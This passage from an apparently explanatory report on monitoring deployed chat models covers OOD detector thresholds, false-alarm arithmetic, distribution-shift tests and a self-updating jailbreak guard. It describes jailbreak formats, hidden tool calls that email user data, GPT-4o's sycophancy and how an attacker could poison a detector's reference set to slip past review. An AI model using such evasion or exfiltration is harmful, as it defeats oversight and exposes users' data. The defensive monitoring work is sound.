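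OpenAI has measured something closer to P(*F* | *S* > *t*) in real use. It looked for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and had AI judges check them against the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation. But worsening mood is not an OOD score, and it usually appears only after the model has said something wrong.

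## Thresholds, false alarms and what to do with a warning

A developer deploying an OOD detector must choose a reference set, a threshold and a response to each alarm. These choices affect one another, because the reference set largely determines which harmless users trigger alarms, and the number of alarms limits what the developer can do about each one.

### What the reference set makes unusual

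| Reference set | Who has it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training data | The model's developer, and everyone for a few open models such as Olmo 3 | The training covered little like this |
| Past traffic judged safe | The company that runs the service | Users of this service rarely did this before |
| A public dataset | Anyone | The conversation differs from that dataset |

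Alignment data are the most direct choice, but they contain harmful requests paired with refusals, so a detector that reads only the prompt will treat those requests as normal. If the developer removes those requests, the detector will raise alarms on familiar requests that the model reliably refuses. Feng and colleagues take their reference conversations from the guard's training data rather than the assistant's, so a high score mainly suggests that the guard's verdict is unreliable.

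A company that builds a product on someone else's model often has only its own traffic. That traffic includes the languages and habits of its real users, which should reduce false alarms, but it also includes failures that nobody noticed. Inputs that are rare on one service may also be well covered by the model's training. For example, a shop with English-speaking customers may get its first Swahili question long after the developer trained the model on Swahili.

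Public datasets can be a poor match for the traffic a detector will monitor. *AdaptiveGuard* describes a guard for a toll-road company's customer assistant. The researchers trained it on public prompts and kept only those under 100 characters, because the company's customers usually write short queries. A detector fitted to such prompts may treat a prompt as unusual partly because it is long. Several of the jailbreaks in their test wrap a request in a role-play scenario or a block of code, so length alone could be enough to detect some of them.

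### Setting the threshold

Suppose the developer holds back *n* safe conversations, and *k* of them score above a candidate threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule called conformal risk control. Adapted to a score that rises with danger, it picks the lowest threshold for which:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

For a target false positive rate of 1% and a sample of 999 safe conversations, the developer sets the threshold so that at most 9 of them score above it. With fewer than 99 conversations, no threshold can satisfy this rule. The rule keeps the false positive rate at or below the target on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the rate at or below the target with a probability the developer chooses, but it needs a higher threshold and usually more data.

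The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. If a monitor flags 1% of safe messages independently, it will flag about 18% of safe conversations with 20 messages. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by calibrating the threshold on whole conversations, counting a conversation as flagged if any step in it crosses the threshold.

Both versions assume that the held-back conversations come from the same distribution as the deployment traffic. The guarantee therefore no longer holds when the traffic shifts, which is when an OOD detector is supposed to be useful. In MOOD, the threshold that gave a 1% false alarm rate on familiar conversations gave 98.4% on Swahili ones.

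Calibration can't make up for a weak score. A monitor based on Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a dataset where testers tried to provoke harmful answers. It caught nearly all the unsafe examples in another dataset, for which it had a classifier fine-tuned on similar data.

### The arithmetic for a million conversations

The guard with Mahalanobis distance achieved an average recall of 44.8% on MOOD. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are unsafe, a monitor with that recall catches 448 of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 safe conversations, so only 448 of its 10,438 alarms, or 4.3%, are correct.

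The last three rows of the table include a distribution shift, with 20,000 of the safe conversations in a language new to the detector. The monitors flag these conversations at the rates measured for Swahili.

| Monitor and traffic | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 388 | 9,990 | 3.7% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 448 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| Guard alone, new language | 388 | 9,790 | 3.8% |
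| Guard + Mahalanobis, new language | 448 | 29,470 | 1.5% |
| The same, with 20 examples of the language in the reference set | 448 | 11,310 | 3.8% |

A harmless change in 2% of the traffic nearly triples the number of false alarms. After the developer adds the 20 examples, alarms from the combined monitor are correct as often as the guard's alarms alone, and the combined monitor catches 60 more failures.

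Even when 96% of alarms are false, an alarm is informative, because a flagged conversation is 43 times as likely as a random one to be unsafe. About one in 1,800 unflagged conversations is unsafe.

The example depends heavily on the assumed failure rate and mix of failures. If only 100 conversations in a million were unsafe, 0.4% of alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the mix of unforeseen failures in advance, and the 44.8% figure is a plain average over MOOD's eight unsafe test sets, which treats them as equally common. If all 1,000 failures were insecure code, the monitor would catch 18 of them, and 0.2% of alarms would be correct. If they were all attempts to control the user, it would catch 878, and 8.1% of alarms would be correct.

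In Feng and colleagues' tests, raising the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2% increased this monitor's average recall from 34.9% to 56.3%. In the example, that catches 214 more failures and adds 14,985 false alarms, or about 70 for each extra failure caught.

### Tests on the traffic as a whole

A developer can also test whether the traffic as a whole has changed, most simply by counting alarms. In the example above, the combined monitor normally flags about 104 of every 10,000 conversations, give or take 10. After conversations in the new language begin, it flags about 299. On a busy service the increase is obvious within a day, but the developer can't tell from the count whether anything harmful has happened.

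More formal methods differ in what they test for and in the labels they need. A label here is a trusted judgement of whether a response was right or safe.

| Method | What it reports | Labels on reference data | Labels on new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Whether the traffic differs from the reference data | Not for the test itself | None |
| Sequential risk test | Whether the error rate has risen too far | Yes | Yes, possibly late |
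| Prediction-powered version | The same | Yes | A few, plus many by another model |
| Error estimator | Whether likely errors have become more common | Yes | None |
| Thresholded confidence | An estimated error rate | Yes | None |

**Two-sample tests.** *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to test whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. The best method ran every image through a trained classifier, then compared the two sets' output probabilities one label at a time. With *K* labels and a significance level of 5%, it reported a shift if any single comparison was significant at 5%/*K*. When the shift affected every image, the test detected it in 61% of cases with 50 images. When the shift affected a tenth of the images, the test detected it in 54% of cases with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. Alignment failures are far rarer than one in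 ten, so a test like this is more likely to detect a new group of users than a new kind of failure.

The test will also flag changes that don't matter. It found a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, apparently because people's sixes slant differently in each. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to separate old data from new. They then collected true labels for the images it most confidently classified as new and checked the original model's accuracy on those. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For a chat model, the equivalent is to have people read the most unusual conversations first.

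**Sequential tests for harm.** Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test the error rate directly. From labelled reference data they compute an upper bound *U* on the normal error rate. As labels arrive from deployment, they keep updating a lower bound *L*<sub>t</sub> on the error rate so far, and raise an alarm when:

*L*<sub>t</sub> > *U* + ε

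Here ε is the increase the developer will tolerate. The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, no matter how often anyone checks. In one test on handwritten digits, shifting the digits sideways was the only change that consistently harmed the classifier, even though to a person it looks like the mildest change.

Repeating an ordinary significance test gives no such protection. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a standard test at the 5% level each time a new score arrived, which is a common way to monitor an automated judge. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

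The sequential test needs many labelled conversations when failures are rare. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 labelled conversations will contain about 10 failures instead of 2. An average over the whole history also responds slowly to change. After a million conversations with a failure rate of 0.1%, a jump to 1% takes another 125,000 conversations to bring the overall average to 0.2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does.

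When human labels are scarce, labels from a model can supplement them. Suppose a model labels 2% of 10,000 new conversations unsafe. On another 500 conversations, people label 15 unsafe (3%) and the model labels 11 unsafe (2.2%). The model's rate is 0.8 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 2.8%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applied this correction to a small question-answering model, using one true label and 15 model-made labels at each step. The alarm came about 30 steps earlier than with true labels alone, or about 80 steps earlier when GPT-4.1 supplied the extra labels. Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm was about 170 steps late, and the default settings in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm.

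To detect harmful shifts without new labels, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict which inputs the first one gets badly wrong, then monitor how often its prediction exceeds a threshold. The method can work even when the second model is fairly inaccurate. In tests on data such as house prices and credit records, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but found 40–90% of the large errors.

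Their limit on false alarms assumes that inputs the first model handles well but the second model flags do not become more common in deployment. Replacing the second model with an OOD score would violate this assumption in the Swahili example, where safe conversations that are flagged rise from 1.0% to 2.9% of all conversations. The test would then signal a harmful shift that had not occurred.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a classifier's error rate on new, unlabelled data in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If the classifier gets 8% of labelled reference examples wrong, they find the confidence level that 8% of those examples fall below. If 15% of new examples fall below the same level, the estimated error rate is 15%. This method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on images and text. But they prove that no method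 of this kind works for every shift, because the same unlabelled inputs are compatible with different right answers, so any estimate without new labels depends on an assumption about how the data have changed.

### When the judge or the model has changed

Something other than the users can trigger an alarm about traffic. Xie points out that the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves and the policy on refusals can all drift. The monitor can also change if it relies on a model that another company updates without notice.

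Li separates these causes by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Nothing in the product can affect these examples, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. When Li switched the judge from one Gemini version to another, the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, which also set off the main alarm, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The judge in these tests scored answer quality, but a developer could check a guard model in the same way.

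A developer can check the assistant by holding the prompts fixed and collecting new responses. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test of this kind, which detected changes in toxicity and translation quality from hundreds of prompts. Such a test suits failures like GPT-4o's sycophancy, where the change was in the model rather than its users, but only if the developer has chosen to measure sycophancy.

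Averages over all traffic can hide a local problem. When Li made quality fall slightly in a single topic, a test on the pooled scores never detected the drop, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the items. Separate tests for each topic did detect it. A test on pooled scores could also miss a safety failure confined to one language.

### What to do about one flagged conversation

**Human review** gives the most trustworthy answer, but it is slow. If each alarm takes two minutes, the 10,438 alarms in the example take 348 hours, or 47 minutes per failure found. The new language raises the total to nearly 1,000 hours, and the extra work needs reviewers who read that language. Chat users will not wait for a review, so it mostly helps to prevent future failures.

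**A stronger monitor** can check the flagged conversations before people review them. At Li's prices, checking an exchange of about 600 tokens costs $0.000195 with a cheap monitor and $0.00156 with a strong one. A million cheap checks cost $195, and strong checks on the 10,438 alarms add $16. If the strong monitor confirmed 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 403 failures and 500 false alarms would remain, and human review would take 30 hours instead of 348. The strong monitor could not recover the 552 failures that the cheap one missed. Using the strong monitor on all million exchanges would cost only $1,560, so a cheap first stage makes sense mainly for very large volumes or long transcripts.

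**A cautious reply** takes effect at once. The system can refuse, ask what the user means, or make an agent wait for approval before it acts. With 22 false alarms for every true one, a cautious reply is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents is more than 22 times as great as the harm done by bothering a harmless user. With the new language, it must be more than 66 times as great. A clarifying question might meet that condition when a refusal would not. The false alarms are also spread unevenly, so refusing flagged requests would shut out nearly everyone who writes in the new language.

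This response can come too late for agents. In MOOD's hidden tool calls, the assistant has already emailed the user's data by the time the conversation is complete. To prevent this, a monitor would have to score the call before the system carries it out, and it would have less text to work with than Feng and colleagues' detectors had.

**New training data** address the cause. After reviewers label the flagged conversations, the developer can train the guard or the assistant on them. The developer then has to refit any detector that uses the retrained model's features and reset its threshold.

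### Updating a guard automatically

*AdaptiveGuard* does this last step without reviewers. Its guard, a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, labels prompts safe or unsafe. When a prompt's Mahalanobis distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the training scores, the system treats the prompt as a new kind of jailbreak and trains the guard on it by adjusting a small set of added weights.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. It caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. They then updated the guard on one type of attack at a time and measured how many held-out attacks of that type it blocked:

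| | AdaptiveGuard | Llama Guard, with the same updates |
|---|---|---|
| Updates needed to reach its best result (median) | 2 | 4 |
| F1 on ordinary prompts afterwards (median) | 85% | 80% |
| Time per update | 0.60 s | 2.04 s |

The F1 and time figures for Llama Guard are for the 8-billion-parameter version. A single guard trained on all ten attacks in turn blocked every held-out attack. These results show that a small guard can learn a new attack format quickly and with few resources, without forgetting much.

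The detection results are less impressive than they look. The detector had trained on 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to help it separate jailbreaks from ordinary text, so jailbreaks in general were not new to it. The published figures also imply about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%, although the threshold would give 1% on the training data. More than half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. If only one in 1,000 were, 2.7% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

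The updates used only the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly. In real traffic, most flagged prompts would be harmless, and a guard updated on them would learn to label them unsafe. If training on two examples is enough to make the guard block an attack, training on a few mislabelled ones might make it block a harmless format. One of the ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu, and the test included no harmless prompts in Zulu, so a guard that blocked the whole language would have scored 100% on that attack.

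### Mistakes in the reference set

Adding harmless cases to the reference set can also make the detector miss failures. If reviewers mistakenly cleared one in ten of the 448 true alarms, about 45 unsafe conversations would enter the reference set. If those conversations shared a format, the detector could stop flagging that format, since 20 examples were enough to make most Swahili conversations look normal. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses only the closest example is even more sensitive to such mistakes, because one wrongly cleared conversation is enough to make near copies of it look familiar.

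An attacker could send harmless messages in an odd format until reviewers clear them, then use the same format for a harmful request.

Reviewers therefore need to judge the assistant's response as well as the user's intent. If they add only conversations that the assistant handled properly to the reference set, the detector moves closer to what Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. As a further safeguard, suggested by Li's fixed examples, the developer can keep a set of known failures out of all training and measure recall on it before accepting any change to the reference set. For a new language, the failure set should include failures in that language. The developer could produce them by machine translation, as Feng and colleagues did with safe conversations.
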